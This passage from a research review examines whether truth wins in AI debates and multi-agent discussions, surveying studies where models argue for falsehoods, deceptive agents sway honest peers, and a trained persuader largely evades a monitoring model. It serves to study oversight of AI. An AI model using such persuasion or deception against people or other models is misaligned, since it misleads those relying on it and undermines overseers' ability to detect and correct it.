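Checking facts would offer little protection. Liu and colleagues instructed both sides to stick to the facts of the story, and most of the rewriting changed only how a debater connected those facts. Holland and colleagues also warn that how truthful evidence is framed can shape how people interpret it.

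Judges who relied on physical evidence seemed to do better. Among people who explained their verdicts, those who cited such evidence were right 77 percent of the time, and the rest 46 percent. Most of this difference comes from the necklace story, where 29 of the 34 people who cited physical evidence were right, compared with four of the other 16. Hardly anyone cited physical evidence in the two stories where judges did worst. People who relied on it were still swayed by style, and chose the altered side 69 percent of the time.

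Judges' confidence did not reliably indicate whether they were right. Counting only the verdicts that Carro and colleagues' human judges gave with at least 75 percent confidence raised accuracy from 61 to 74 percent. But in the detective debates, the most confident judges were right less than half the time.

People also had trouble noticing the rhetoric. After giving their verdicts, 55 percent of those who had read an altered debate reported some bias in the arguments, compared with 49 percent of those who had read a plain one. Only 30 percent correctly named the altered side. Those who did chose that side less often than everyone else (48 percent against 63), but they were no better at finding the culprit (52 percent against 51). The altered side was telling the truth in half of the altered debates, so distrusting it was as likely to lead to a wrong answer as a right one.

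## Whether a speaker argues better for what it believes

Truthful arguments may have an advantage partly because models argue better for claims they believe. A model that believes a claim is false may hedge, concede points or overlook the best arguments for it.

### Debates about moral questions

In 2025, before the experiments with human judges described above, Carro and colleagues tested this idea on 300 questions with no answer key. Most were moral dilemmas, such as whether a teacher should ignore cheating by a struggling student who needs to pass. Others asked for opinions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity.

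The researchers treated a model's stable answer as its belief. They asked OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash each question five times, took each model's most common answer, then asked again in different words. If any of the four models changed its answer, the researchers dropped the question, which left 145 questions. They concede that this is a fairly weak measure of belief.

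The four models then debated one another over three rounds, and the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku judged. In some debates, a model could choose its side after reading a description of a judge who would probably disagree with it. For example, a model that put duty above retribution read that the judge was vindictive and inclined towards vigilante justice. All four models often switched to the side the judge seemed to favour, but rarely switched without such a description. A supervisor therefore can't assume that debaters who know something about their judge will choose the side they believe.

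The description of the judge was fictitious, since Haiku was told to be objective. When both debaters wrote at the same time, o3 was the most persuasive, with a rating of +110.7. It won 61 percent of its debates against Sonnet (+12.9), 69 percent against GPT-4o (−35.3) and 80 percent against Gemini (−88.3). All four models had higher ratings when they argued for their own view, and consultants also won more often when they argued for theirs. When debaters took turns, Sonnet was about as persuasive as o3 if each argued for its own view, but Sonnet's overall rating was lower because it did much worse when arguing against its view.

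However, this advantage may come from the judge's opinions. In the debates where both sides wrote simultaneously, Haiku favoured the same side of a given question 84.5 percent of the time on average, whichever models were debating. Carro and colleagues infer that Haiku's prior views played a substantial role. Many of the questions have a conventional answer, such as whether a personal trainer should claim qualifications they don't have, and Haiku probably agreed with the debaters on most of these.

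A judge that ignored every argument could produce the same pattern if it shared the debaters' opinions on most questions. Having the debaters swap sides doesn't solve this, because the judge would still favor the conventional answer. A better test would take two models that disagree on a question, have each defend the same answer, and check whether the one that believes it wins more often.

### Better arguments that lose

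Carro and colleagues also had a version of GPT-5 compare pairs of arguments. The same model wrote both arguments in a pair, on the same question, but one defended the model's own view and the other opposed it. They did not tell GPT-5 which was which. It more often rated the argument against the model's view as clearer, more relevant and better supported (p < .0001 for each), although models won fewer debates when arguing against their own views.

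Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes effort and so produces more elaborate stories, which can look like better arguments. But that finding is about people, and they doubt it applies to language models. A simpler explanation is that the two judges had different tasks. Haiku decided which answer was right, while GPT-5 rated single arguments outside their debates, so the argument for a weaker position could be rated higher and still lose. An unconventional answer also needs more support. Few people need examples to see why a trainer shouldn't invent qualifications, but someone defending the lie has to provide them.

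The fictitious judge may have contributed too. According to the published instructions, debaters read the judge's description both when they chose a side and while they argued. A debater opposing its own view was therefore often writing for a sympathetic but imaginary reader. An argument aimed at a vindictive judge can be clear and relevant and still fail to persuade Haiku.

### When the belief is wrong

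Carro and colleagues conclude that their results support the premise that lies are harder to defend than to refute. But their questions had no correct answers, so the most they can show is an advantage for belief. How much this would help the truth depends on how often the speaker is right. Let a be the share of two-choice questions on which a model's own answer is correct. Let B be its belief advantage, meaning its win rate when arguing for its own answer minus its win rate when arguing against it. If belief is the only thing that matters, and matters equally on every question, then

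truth advantage = (2a − 1) × B.

With a belief advantage of 20 points, a model that is right 90 percent of the time has a truth advantage of 16 points. A model that is right half the time has none, and one that is right only 30 percent of the time argues eight points better for falsehoods.

Jones and colleagues came closer to separating belief from truth in the last of their four experiments, where some of the persuaders were people. These persuaders first answered every question themselves. The researchers then told them at random which answer to defend, so about half the time they argued against their own. In the final conversation, the listener always started out with the opposite answer to the one the persuader was defending. The persuaders changed the listener's mind this often:

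| Persuader's task | Answer is true | Answer is false |
|---|---|---|
| Defend own initial answer | 56% | 43% |
| Argue against own initial answer | 74% | 26% |

People succeeded 50 percent of the time when arguing for their own answer and 48 percent when arguing for the other one, so belief alone made almost no difference. If people argued better for what they believed, that would explain why they did worst with falsehoods they had not believed, but not why they did best with truths they had not believed.

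The table covers only 123 conversations, and the difference between its rows is borderline significant (p = .051). In the conversations behind the 26 percent figure, both the persuader and the listener had started with the correct answer. The figure may therefore be low mainly because the questions were easier and the listeners harder to mislead, rather than because the persuaders lied badly.

### Conversations and bare hints

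If the advantage comes from how well a speaker argues, it should disappear when the speaker gives no argument. In their third experiment, Jones and colleagues had some people discuss questions with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for up to five minutes. Others saw only a one-line message stating which answer was correct. Among people who disagreed with the advice and never learned the right answers, the advice succeeded this often:

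| Form of advice | True answer | False answer |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 81% | 48% |
| Bare hint | 25% | 32% |

The true answers were evidently no more plausible at first sight than the false ones, so their advantage must have come from the conversation. Across the four experiments, the models used mathematics more often when defending true answers. They made false statements in 94 percent of conversations when defending a false answer and in 7 percent when defending a true one.

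One weakness of the comparison is that each person's assistant was either right on all of these questions or wrong on all of them, so people may have gradually become suspicious of an assistant that was always wrong. The gap in conversation was only 65 against 59 percent on the first question, which could easily be chance, and it grew later, as this explanation would predict. But on the last question, when both assistants argued for a falsehood, people followed the one that had always been wrong at least as readily as the one that had always been right, which is evidence against the explanation.

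Part of the truth advantage also came from what listeners already knew. When Jones and colleagues pooled conversations from all four experiments, they estimated the advantage at about one point for listeners who were 50 percent confident in their initial answer and 17 points for those who were 90 percent confident. Listeners who were confident and right were hard to mislead, but confidence did much less to stop listeners from correcting wrong answers.

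### Models against paid persuaders

People are a useful comparison because they are usually less persuasive than current models. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid 888 people for correct answers in a ten-question quiz. The two-option questions covered trivia, common misconceptions ("illusions") and forecasts. Some people took the quiz alone, while others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or with a human persuader who earned a bonus for success. On each question, Claude or the human was randomly assigned to argue for the correct or the incorrect answer.

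People chose the answer that Claude recommended 88.6 percent of the time when it was correct and 45.7 percent when it was wrong. For human persuaders, the figures were 85.1 and 35.4 percent. Claude was significantly more persuasive in both cases, but its lead was larger for wrong answers (10.3 points) than for correct ones (3.5 points). The gap between correct and wrong answers was therefore smaller for Claude (43 points) than for human persuaders (50 points).

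Most of this advantage existed before anyone argued. People who took the quiz alone were right 70.2 percent of the time, so the correct answer was already about 40 points ahead of the wrong one. From that baseline, Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points when it argued for the correct answer and lowered it by 15.1 points when it argued for the wrong one. Human persuaders raised or lowered accuracy by 7.8 points. By these figures, which don't exactly match the first set, human persuaders left the correct answer's lead unchanged and Claude reduced it by about three points.

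However, Claude had more correct answers to overturn than wrong ones to fix, because about 70 out of 100 answers would have been right without help. On net, Claude corrected about 41 percent of the wrong answers and overturned about 22 percent of the right ones. Human persuaders corrected 26 percent and overturned 11 percent. The truth advantage, measured as the difference between these two rates, was 19 points for Claude and 15 for people, so Claude, the more persuasive speaker, had the larger advantage.

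When Claude was the persuader, the advantage of truthful arguments also grew during the quiz. Agreement with the wrong answers it argued for fell by about 1.6 points per question, while agreement with the correct ones stayed roughly level. Human persuaders showed no such decline. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 was significantly more persuasive than the earlier human persuaders only when it argued for wrong answers (34.7 against 28.2 percent).

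Liu and colleagues attributed about 1.5 points of Claude's overall lead to words expressing complete certainty, such as "absolutely" and "completely", although their analysis cannot prove cause and effect. People who doubt a claim may hesitate to use such words. A model that can use them regardless of what it would otherwise answer lacks this hesitation, which removes one advantage that truthful arguments would have.

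### Whether the advantage shrinks as persuaders improve

In Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, human persuaders succeeded 65 percent of the time with the truth and 33 percent with a falsehood, a statistically significant difference (p = .001). GPT-5 succeeded 78 percent of the time with the truth and 63 percent with a falsehood, which was not significant (p = .060). The truth's advantage was larger for people than for GPT-5, but that difference could easily have been chance (p = .271), so the experiment doesn't show that telling the truth helps people more.

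They nevertheless suggest that the advantage may shrink as AI systems become more persuasive, because a more skilled persuader may depend less on having a good case. Human persuaders also conceded in 6.4 percent of their conversations, while GPT-5 never conceded in 702. If people gave up mainly when defending falsehoods, as earlier models did, this would explain part of the humans' larger gap.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found, across 91,000 conversations, that models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, and that larger models tended to be more persuasive. But claims by GPT-4.5, one of the largest models tested, were less accurate than those by the much older GPT-3.5. This finding is about the accuracy of individual claims, so it doesn't show whether a model arguing the correct side of a question keeps its advantage.

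All of these conversations had a single persuader. Khan and colleagues also saw the gap narrow in consultancy, which has a single persuader too. They saw it grow only when two debaters competed, and those debaters could quote a text.

Carro and colleagues' moral debates had no such text, and the advantage a model gained from arguing for its own view did not clearly rise or fall with its debating skill. When debaters took turns, this advantage was small both for o3, the strongest debater, and for Gemini, one of the two weakest. The debates included only four models, which is too few to establish a trend.

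How training would affect the advantage depends on its source. Carro and colleagues' debaters had all been trained in ways that encourage honesty, which may be why they were less persuasive when arguing against their own views. Rewarding a model for winning from either side would tend to reduce that weakness. An advantage that comes from checkable evidence, or from what the listener already knows, doesn't depend on the speaker's reluctance to argue for a falsehood.

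## One model arguing for a falsehood among honest models

A model that reads a false argument will often also read true ones from other models working on the same question. *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* tested the simplest version of this, with one neutral, true answer against one forceful, false answer. Mahak Agarwal and Divyam Khanna took questions, such as whether sharks can get cancer, from TruthfulQA, a collection built around common misconceptions. The judge was a copy of the model that wrote both answers. It read them in random order, picked one and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. Neither side could reply to the other.

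The persuasion override rate is the share of questions on which the judge picks the falsehood. Agarwal and Khanna also wanted to know how firmly the judge believed its wrong picks, so they weighted each question by a confidence score c:

confidence-weighted rate = (sum of c over the wrong picks) / (sum of c over all picks).

The value of c is the judge's rating divided by five, multiplied by the probability that the model assigned to its preferred answer. A rating of 4 and a probability of 0.92 give 0.8 × 0.92, or about 0.74.

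Suppose a judge answers five questions. It is right on three, with confidence scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, and wrong on two, with scores of 0.9 and 0.8. The plain override rate is 40 percent. The confidence-weighted rate is 1.7/3.2, or 53 percent, because the judge was more confident in its wrong answers. If its confidence in those two answers had been 0.3 and 0.2, the weighted rate would be 25 percent.

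The formula for the weighted rate only compares the judge's confidence in wrong picks with its confidence in right ones. A judge that is wrong on 40 percent of the questions gets a weighted rate of 40 percent whether its confidence is always 0.9 or always 0.5. A high rate is therefore not by itself a sign that the judge was confidently wrong, although Agarwal and Khanna read it as one.

The tests covered five open-weight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and both speakers had the same word limit, which ranged from 30 to 300. Falsehoods misled every model some of the time. For most models, the weighted rate of being misled was lowest when the limit was 90 to 120 words. At higher limits, it rose again for Mistral 7B and stayed fairly low for Microsoft's Phi-4 14B. But Phi-4 gave high confidence ratings even when it was wrong, so a supervisor could not have used those ratings to find its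 mistakes.

Only the speaker arguing for the falsehood was allowed to persuade, so separating the effect of style from the effect of truth would take two more tests. In one, a forceful speaker would defend the truth against a neutral speaker defending the falsehood. In the other, both speakers would be forceful. If the forceful speaker did equally well with either answer, style would explain the whole effect. In Liu and colleagues' detective debates, persuasive styles helped correct and incorrect sides about equally. The judge, a small model, may also have preferred the falsehood before reading any arguments, since the questions were chosen because they invite misconceptions.

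### One deceptive agent in a group of three

In *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2024), the honest models could reply to the deceptive one. Three copies of a model each answered a multiple-choice question, then read one another's answers and reasoning and answered again. After three rounds in total, a majority vote decided the group's answer. The researchers gave one copy a wrong answer, told it to convince the others, and reminded it in every round to keep that answer.

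One question was why programs written in C are prone to buffer overflows, in which data spills past the memory set aside for it. The correct answer was that C's built-in functions don't check the length of text. The deceptive copy of GPT-3.5 argued that the cause was a missing check on external memory. Both honest copies started with the correct answer. In the second round, one of them called the wrong answer "more encompassing" and switched to it. The other then faced two peers with the same wrong answer, and switched in the third round.

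Amayuelas and colleagues measured such effects in two ways. One is the change in the majority's accuracy between the first round and the last. The other is the change in agreement, meaning the average share of the other models that give the same answer as the deceptive agent. If the deceptive agent is persuasive, accuracy should fall and agreement should rise. They ran 100 questions from each of four collections, five times over. The table gives the change in accuracy followed by the change in agreement, in percentage points:

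| Model | General knowledge (MMLU) | Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | Medicine (MedMCQA) | Law (Scalr) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −29.6 / +27.5 | −25.6 / +40.1 | −20.0 / +39.8 | −22.2 / +35.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | −25.4 / +39.1 | −12.2 / +32.9 | −23.2 / +42.9 | −14.4 / +41.9 |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | −23.2 / +20.0 | −9.2 / +17.7 | −11.8 / +26.5 | −9.4 / +29.9 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | −8.6 / +9.8 | −16.6 / +19.4 | −9.0 / +23.4 | −10.6 / +23.3 |
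| GPT-4o | −6.0 / −10.0 | +2.6 / −10.4 | −5.6 / −4.7 | +8.8 / −5.9 |

GPT-4o was the only model whose agreement with the deceptive agent fell, but this overstates its resistance to persuasion. At first, the deceptive copy of GPT-4o often gave the correct answer instead of its assigned falsehood. On general knowledge questions, it did so 33 percent of the time in the first round and 16 percent in the last. As it switched to the falsehood, its agreement with the honest copies would have fallen even if they had never changed their answers.

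The honest copies' own accuracy is better evidence. For GPT-4o, it barely changed on general knowledge (85.0 to 83.5 percent) or misconceptions (66.6 to 65.3 percent), rose five points on law, and fell seven on medicine. For GPT-3.5, it fell by 21 to 28 points on every collection.

Each model played both the deceiver and the models it tried to deceive, so GPT-4o may have resisted falsehoods well or merely argued for them badly. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) gives reason to doubt that it resists them in general. After three turns of misleading persuasion on hard multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o kept the correct answer in only 27 percent of cases, though it had no honest peer to support it.

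### The deceptive agent's vote

Amayuelas and colleagues report that a deceptive agent lowered the group's accuracy by 10 to almost 40 percent. Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026), in *When collaboration fails*, give the same range for a similar experiment. Part of such a drop can come from the deceptive agent's own vote rather than from its persuading the others.

If three honest models answer independently and each is right 80 percent of the time, their majority vote is right 89.6 percent of the time. If one of the three always votes for the wrong answer instead, the majority is right only when both of the others are, which happens 64 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8). This drop of more than 25 percentage points occurs even if no model changes its answer.

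The figures in the table avoid most of this problem, since they compare two rounds and the deceptive agent votes in both. Its vote still magnifies the effect of persuasion, because the group loses its correct majority if just one honest copy is persuaded. The accuracy of the honest copies excludes the deceptive agent's vote. For GPT-3.5 that accuracy fell sharply, so the discussions did change the copies' answers.

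The distinction also explains why larger groups helped only partly. On TruthfulQA, groups of up to six had higher accuracy than groups of three, as expected from the arithmetic. With five members instead of three, the fixed wrong vote in the example above would lower accuracy by about 12 points instead of 26. But accuracy still fell from round to round in about the same proportion. Adding rounds, up to nine in total, didn't help, and models that had adopted the wrong answer did not return to the correct one.

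Amayuelas and colleagues also tried to make the deceptive agent more persuasive with best-of-N sampling. On TruthfulQA, GPT-3.5's loss of accuracy grew from 25.6 to 32.4 points, and GPT-4o's gain of 2.6 points became a loss of 5.0. However, agreement with GPT-3.5's deceptive agent rose by 30 points instead of 40, so the two measures conflict on whether the selected arguments were more persuasive. Amayuelas and colleagues used best-of-N sampling only for the agent arguing for the falsehood, whereas Khan and colleagues used it for both sides of their debates and found that judges became more accurate.

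### One model that decides for the group

In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) replaced the vote with a single model that read the answers and reasons of five peers and then decided. The researchers varied how many peers were deceptive, using GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and four other models.

Most of the deciding models withstood one or two deceptive peers, but their accuracy collapsed when there were three. With five, Google's Gemma 3 12B was right less than 10 percent of the time. Ko and colleagues compare this to human conformity, but the models may have been judging reasonably, since three matching answers out of five are evidence if a model has no reason to suspect its peers. The accuracy of a model that only counted answers and ignored the arguments would collapse at the same point.

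Two other results are harder to explain by counting. A single deceptive peer did more damage when it argued at greater length. Agarwal and Khanna had found no steady effect of length, but they lengthened both speakers' answers, while Ko and colleagues lengthened only the deceptive peer's. Three deceptive peers also did more damage when they were more capable models. For example, Qwen2.5 14B was a more effective deceiver than Qwen2.5 7B.

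*Disagreements in Reasoning* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length before answering hold on to their initial answers more firmly than other models, and that they persuade others far more often when those others can read their reasoning. But when Ko and colleagues put a reasoning model in the deciding role, it was about as susceptible as the others.

The deciding model may also receive the falsehood before it has an answer of its own. In *Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems* (Wiesmeier, Busch and colleagues, 2026), a "team leader" had to calculate the pressure lost by water flowing through a pipe, with help from an adviser. Both were copies of GPT-4o mini. The adviser insisted on a formula with 25 in place of the correct 64, which gives a loss of 0.125 pascals instead of 0.32.

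The leader rejected the wrong formula 47 percent of the time when its instructions warned of misleading advice, and never without a warning. The rejection rate reached 87 percent in some versions that did not ask the leader to be concise. Wiesmeier and colleagues suspect that a leader with room to write works out the problem itself first. But the adviser in these tests was always wrong, so a leader that ignored all advice would have had a perfect score. Warnings had less effect in Amayuelas and colleagues' groups, where the honest models had already answered once. Most models did a little better with a warning, and some did not improve at all.

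### Honest and deceptive outsiders

The groups described so far mostly contained copies of one model, which tend to make the same mistakes. In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) tested whether including a different model makes a group safer or more vulnerable. They began with three copies of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B answering hard competition mathematics problems, then replaced one copy with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. The replacement was honest in some groups and argued for a wrong answer in others.

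The table includes only the honest models. The middle columns cover the first time they revised their answers, and the last column gives their accuracy after five rounds.

| Third member | Answers changed | Changed answers that were wrong | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another Llama | 12.3% | 89.1% | 42% |
| Honest gpt-oss | 42.2% | 35.2% | 71% |
| Deceptive gpt-oss | 44.2% | 90.0% | 22% |

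Nilayam and colleagues call the third column the harmful-revision rate. Unlike Qu and colleagues' measure of the same name, it also counts changes from one wrong answer to another. Changes to a wrong answer made up 11 percent of all answers in the group of Llamas and 40 percent in the group with the deceptive outsider. Most of that increase came from the Llama models changing their answers more than three times as often. The harmful-revision rate rose by less than one point because it measures only the share of changes that end in a wrong answer.

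This matters for the advice that Nilayam and colleagues draw from their results. They calculate how likely an outsider must be to deceive before adding one does more harm than good. For this group, the break-even probability is 98 percent on their measure but about 59 percent on final accuracy. An honest outsider adds 29 points to final accuracy and a deceptive one removes 20, so adding an outsider raises expected accuracy only if the chance of deception is below 29/49.

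The same figures allow a rough comparison of truth and falsehood, because one model played both parts. The honest outsider removed half of the error (29 of 58 points), and the deceptive one removed nearly half of the accuracy (20 of 42 points). On these figures, truth had hardly any advantage. But the honest outsider had to find the answer itself and was presumably sometimes wrong, which would make truth look weaker than it is.

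The effects were smaller in other groups. When GPT-4.1 answered the same kind of questions, 73.6 percent of its changed answers were wrong in a group of its own copies, compared with 58.8 percent in a group with an honest gpt-oss and 75.7 percent in a group with a deceptive one.

Nilayam and colleagues then asked whether an honest outsider could protect a group that already had a deceptive member. They took the questions that all the honest models had answered correctly at the start, and counted how often at least one of those models was wrong at the end:

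| Honest models and subject | No deceptive agent | Deceptive copy | Deceptive copy and honest gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, mathematics | 13.6% | 30.8% | 6.1% |
| GPT-4.1, mathematics | 8.7% | 9.1% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1, science | 0.4% | 7.3% | 2.6% |

The outsider seems to help in every row, but the last two columns cover different honest models. With a deceptive copy alone, the two honest models are both Llamas or both GPT-4.1. In the last column, one of them is the outsider, gpt-oss. Part of the improvement may therefore come from replacing a model that is easy to mislead with one that isn't, whether or not gpt-oss makes the other honest model harder to mislead. An outsider of similar ability would be a fairer test of whether diversity helps.

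A deceptive copy barely changed GPT-4.1's overall results in mathematics, because two opposite effects roughly cancelled out. On some questions the deceptive copy blocked a recovery from a mistake, and on others it stopped the honest copies from talking themselves out of a correct answer. Models also lose correct answers in groups where nobody is deceptive, as the first column shows, so a deceptive agent doesn't cause every loss in its group.

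### A deceptive agent trained to persuade

Most of these deceptive agents were ordinary models following instructions, but Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained one for the task in *Persuasion from Within*. It discussed difficult multiple-choice questions with three honest copies of Qwen3.5-9B for three rounds. Only the honest models' answers counted, so the deceptive agent could do harm only by persuading the other models. It was built on a model with 4 billion parameters, less than half the size of each honest model.

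The honest models were right 68.9 percent of the time when there was no deceptive agent. Their accuracy depended heavily on who tried to mislead them:

| Deceptive agent | Honest models' accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 68.9% |
| Untrained 4B model | 61.0% |
| Best-of-N, as in Amayuelas and colleagues | 57.8% |
| Best-of-N, as in Kraidia and colleagues | 56.4% |
| Best earlier trained persuader | 42.8% |
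| Ju and colleagues' trained agent | 25.4% |

Instructing an agent to deceive lowered the group's score by about eight points, and training it as well lowered the score by more than 43. Results from untrained deceptive agents are therefore a poor guide to the worst case. They also give little indication of what would happen if the honest models received the same training in persuasion, which they did not here.

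A monitoring model that read the transcripts identified the trained agent in only 13.0 percent of the discussions. It also falsely accused an agent in 20.5 percent of the discussions that had no deceptive agent.

Training the honest models worked far better. Ju and colleagues used recordings of attacks to teach them to give the same answers they would have given without an attack. After this training, the models were 68.8 percent accurate under attack and 71.3 percent accurate without one. The protection carried over to the best earlier persuader, against which they scored 68.1 percent.

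However, the researchers did not retrain the deceptive agent against the protected models, so it had no chance to adapt. Models trained to keep their answers may also ignore good corrections along with bad ones. The score of 71.3 percent suggests no overall loss in honest discussions, but models could be switching less often both from wrong answers to right ones and from right to wrong, without lowering the average.

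### When no member has all the facts

In all of these experiments, an honest model could in principle answer the question alone. Discussion matters more when each model knows something that the others don't. Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Truth Is Distributed*, created 120 stories in which characters move an object. Five copies of a model each took the part of one character, saw only some of the moves, and had to work out together where the object ended up. They tested GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5.

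In one story, Hannah and Lucas both see the last move, which takes a turnip to a green pantry. The other three characters see only earlier moves. Everyone reports truthfully in the honest version, but in the deceptive version Hannah claims that the turnip then went back to the green bottle where it had been before. The members read everyone's testimony, discuss it for three rounds and vote privately, with "unknown" allowed as an answer. In both versions, Yan and colleagues left out the vote of the character in Hannah's position and required three of the other four to agree for a majority.

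Honest groups reached a correct majority in 72.5 percent of runs, while groups with a deceptive agent did so in 14.2 percent. Groups with a deceptive agent settled on the false location, or decoy, in 43.3 percent of runs, compared with 4.4 percent for honest groups.

Discussion strengthened existing tendencies. In honest groups, it raised the share with a correct majority by 10.83 points, from about 62 percent after members had read the testimony but before they discussed it. In groups with a deceptive agent, it raised the share with a majority for the decoy by 15.83 points, from 27.5 percent, while the share with a correct majority rose by only about two points. Most of the difference between honest and deceptive groups had appeared before the discussion began.

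Yan and colleagues also tested groups of GPT-5.5 agents in which the deceptive agent left after giving its testimony. When it left without saying anything useful, the other four still reached a correct majority in 93 of the 120 stories. When it left false testimony behind, they did so in only 37. The false testimony therefore did more harm than the missing evidence. The deceptive agent did not need to stay and argue, because honest members kept repeating its claim after it left.

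The drop from 72.5 to 14.2 percent nevertheless exaggerates how badly the honest models reasoned. The researchers told the models that at most one member might be unreliable, and designed the deceptive stories so that exactly two accounts fit the testimony. Either Hannah is unreliable and the turnip is in the pantry, or Lucas is unreliable and it is in the bottle. Lucas knows what he saw, but the other honest members have only the two conflicting reports, so "Unknown" is a reasonable answer for them. A correct majority requires at least two of them to name a location that their evidence doesn't establish.

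The majorities for the decoy are the clearer failure. When groups did reach a majority, they chose the decoy about three times as often as the truth, although the testimony did not favour it. This is possibly because one or two honest members in every story had last seen the object at the decoy location. Their truthful reports may have looked like independent support for the lie.

Observers with no evidence of their own were misled less often than the participants. When three observers read the finished discussions, a majority of them chose the decoy in 18 cases, compared with 51 for the participants. A majority chose the truth in 32 cases, compared with 31 for the participants. When observers joined the discussion instead, decoy majorities among all seven non-deceptive members fell by 90 percent. Correct majorities also fell, and more groups ended without an answer.

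## Whether models are easier to mislead than to correct

Honest models can spread errors through a group without any deceptive agent, because they make mistakes and pass them on. A model that reads its peers' answers will therefore see both right and wrong ones, and whether reading them helps depends partly on which kind influences it more. Qu and colleagues measured the influence of both kinds on the same models and concluded that models are easier to mislead than to correct.

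The study tested four small open-weight models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on 2,500 multiple-choice questions from seven collections. Six scripted peers stated their answers without giving reasons. In one condition, all six gave the correct answer, and in another, all six gave the same wrong answer. In the "mixed" condition, three gave the correct answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one.

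Unanimous wrong peers raised the harmful revision rate by 47 points, from 15.6 percent with mixed peers to 62.9 percent, whereas unanimous correct peers raised the beneficial revision rate by 19 points, from 32.7 to 51.5 percent.

### A lopsided baseline

The mixed condition favours the correct answer, which already has three votes, while no wrong answer has more than one. A model that starts out wrong is therefore already under much of the pressure to switch to the correct answer. Making the peers unanimously correct adds only three more votes for that answer. For a model that starts out right, making them unanimously wrong removes three supporters and gives a single wrong answer all six votes.

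The table gives each model's rates in percent. The last column, calculated from the final rates, covers cases where the six peers agree with one another but not with the model, and either they or the model is right. It shows how often the peers must be right in these cases for the model to gain accuracy by listening to them.

| Model | Harmful revision, mixed → all wrong | Beneficial revision, mixed → all correct | Break-even |
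|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4.1 → 95.5 | 55.6 → 98.2 | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.8 → 79.6 | 44.0 → 59.0 | 57% |
| Mistral 7B | 51.7 → 61.3 | 24.4 → 39.9 | 61% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10.5 → 18.4 | 3.2 → 5.0 | 79% |
| All four | 15.6 → 62.9 | 32.7 → 51.5 | 55% |

Qwen's final rates show that it gave in to unanimous peers almost every time, whether they were right or wrong. It looks twice as easy to mislead as to correct if we compare the increases instead (91 points against 43).

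Another of Qu and colleagues' conditions, in which all six peers said they were unsure, is a more neutral baseline. Qwen changed only 7.4 percent of its answers there. The published rates imply that slightly more than half of its initial answers were correct, so its harmful revision rate was at most about 14 percent and its beneficial rate at most about 16 percent. Compared with this baseline, peers who all gave the same answer raised both rates by more than 80 percentage points.

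Mistral reverses the pattern, with beneficial revision rising by 16 points and harmful revision by 10. Only Gemma, which seldom changed its answer, needs peers that are right much more often than not to break even. For the four models together, the break-even point is 55 percent, a much milder asymmetry than 47 points against 19.

Question difficulty could explain some of the remaining gap. Harmful revisions can happen only on questions the model first got right, and beneficial ones only on questions it first got wrong, which are probably harder. Qu and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also report a comparison on the same questions. When a model had started with a wrong answer, it switched to the answer of unanimous wrong peers 56.8 percent of the time and to that of unanimous correct peers 52.7 percent of the time. These figures include prompts that gave one peer a title such as "team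 leader", which made little difference. The first figure probably understates the influence of wrong peers, because their answer was sometimes the one the model had already chosen.

On questions the model didn't know, then, a bare vote for the truth had no advantage over a bare vote for a falsehood. This is unsurprising, because the message "I go with (B)" doesn't indicate whether B is right. The listener has to judge that from its own knowledge, which had already failed once on these questions.

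### What reasons add

If truthful arguments have an advantage, it should appear when models see their peers' reasoning. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five copies of GPT-4o answer 4,900 difficult exam questions. They then asked each copy again about 1,040 questions on which the copies had disagreed, under three separate conditions: with no information about its peers, with the peers' answers, and with the peers' answers and reasoning.

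The first of these is an important control, because 37 percent of the answers changed even though the model had learned nothing new. Of the 3,277 answers that stayed the same, 960 changed to a peer's answer when the model saw the peers' answers alone. Another 487 changed only when the model also saw the reasoning:

| What moved the model | Wrong to correct | Correct to wrong | Wrong to another wrong answer |
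|---|---|---|---|
| Peers' answers alone | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Only the added reasoning | 146 | 166 | 175 |

The cases that only reasoning could move included slightly more harmful revisions than beneficial ones, although a difference of 20 could easily be chance.

These counts depend on opportunity as well as persuasion. A model can adopt the correct answer only if a peer has given it, and for 49 percent of the stable wrong answers no peer had. Hao and colleagues therefore left those cases out. They also weighted the rest so that initially correct and initially wrong models had the same amount of support among their peers. On this comparison, beneficial changes were more common than harmful ones:

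| What the model read | Harmful changes | Beneficial changes |
|---|---|---|
| Peers' answers | 24.4% | 33.1% |
| Peers' answers and reasoning | 32.1% | 40.4% |

This is the opposite of Qu and colleagues' result. But the advantage of eight or nine points existed even when the peers gave no reasons. Adding reasons raised both rates by seven or eight points, so it made the model more likely to change its answer but not noticeably better at choosing when to.

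The two studies may disagree partly because they differ in how many peers agreed with the model. When no peer shared GPT-4o's initial answer, as in Qu and colleagues' unanimous conditions, harmful changes were more common than beneficial ones, at 68 percent versus 60 with answers alone and 96 percent versus 76 with reasoning. When at least one peer agreed with the model, beneficial changes were more common. The comparison is rough because a model can switch to any of several wrong answers but only one correct answer, and because when a wrong model had no peer on its side, some of those peers were also wrong.

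In a separate experiment, Hao and colleagues wrote reasons for false answers to see how much they added. They told a model that it had previously given the correct answer, then showed it one peer with a wrong answer. The table gives the share of 500 cases in which the model adopted the wrong answer:

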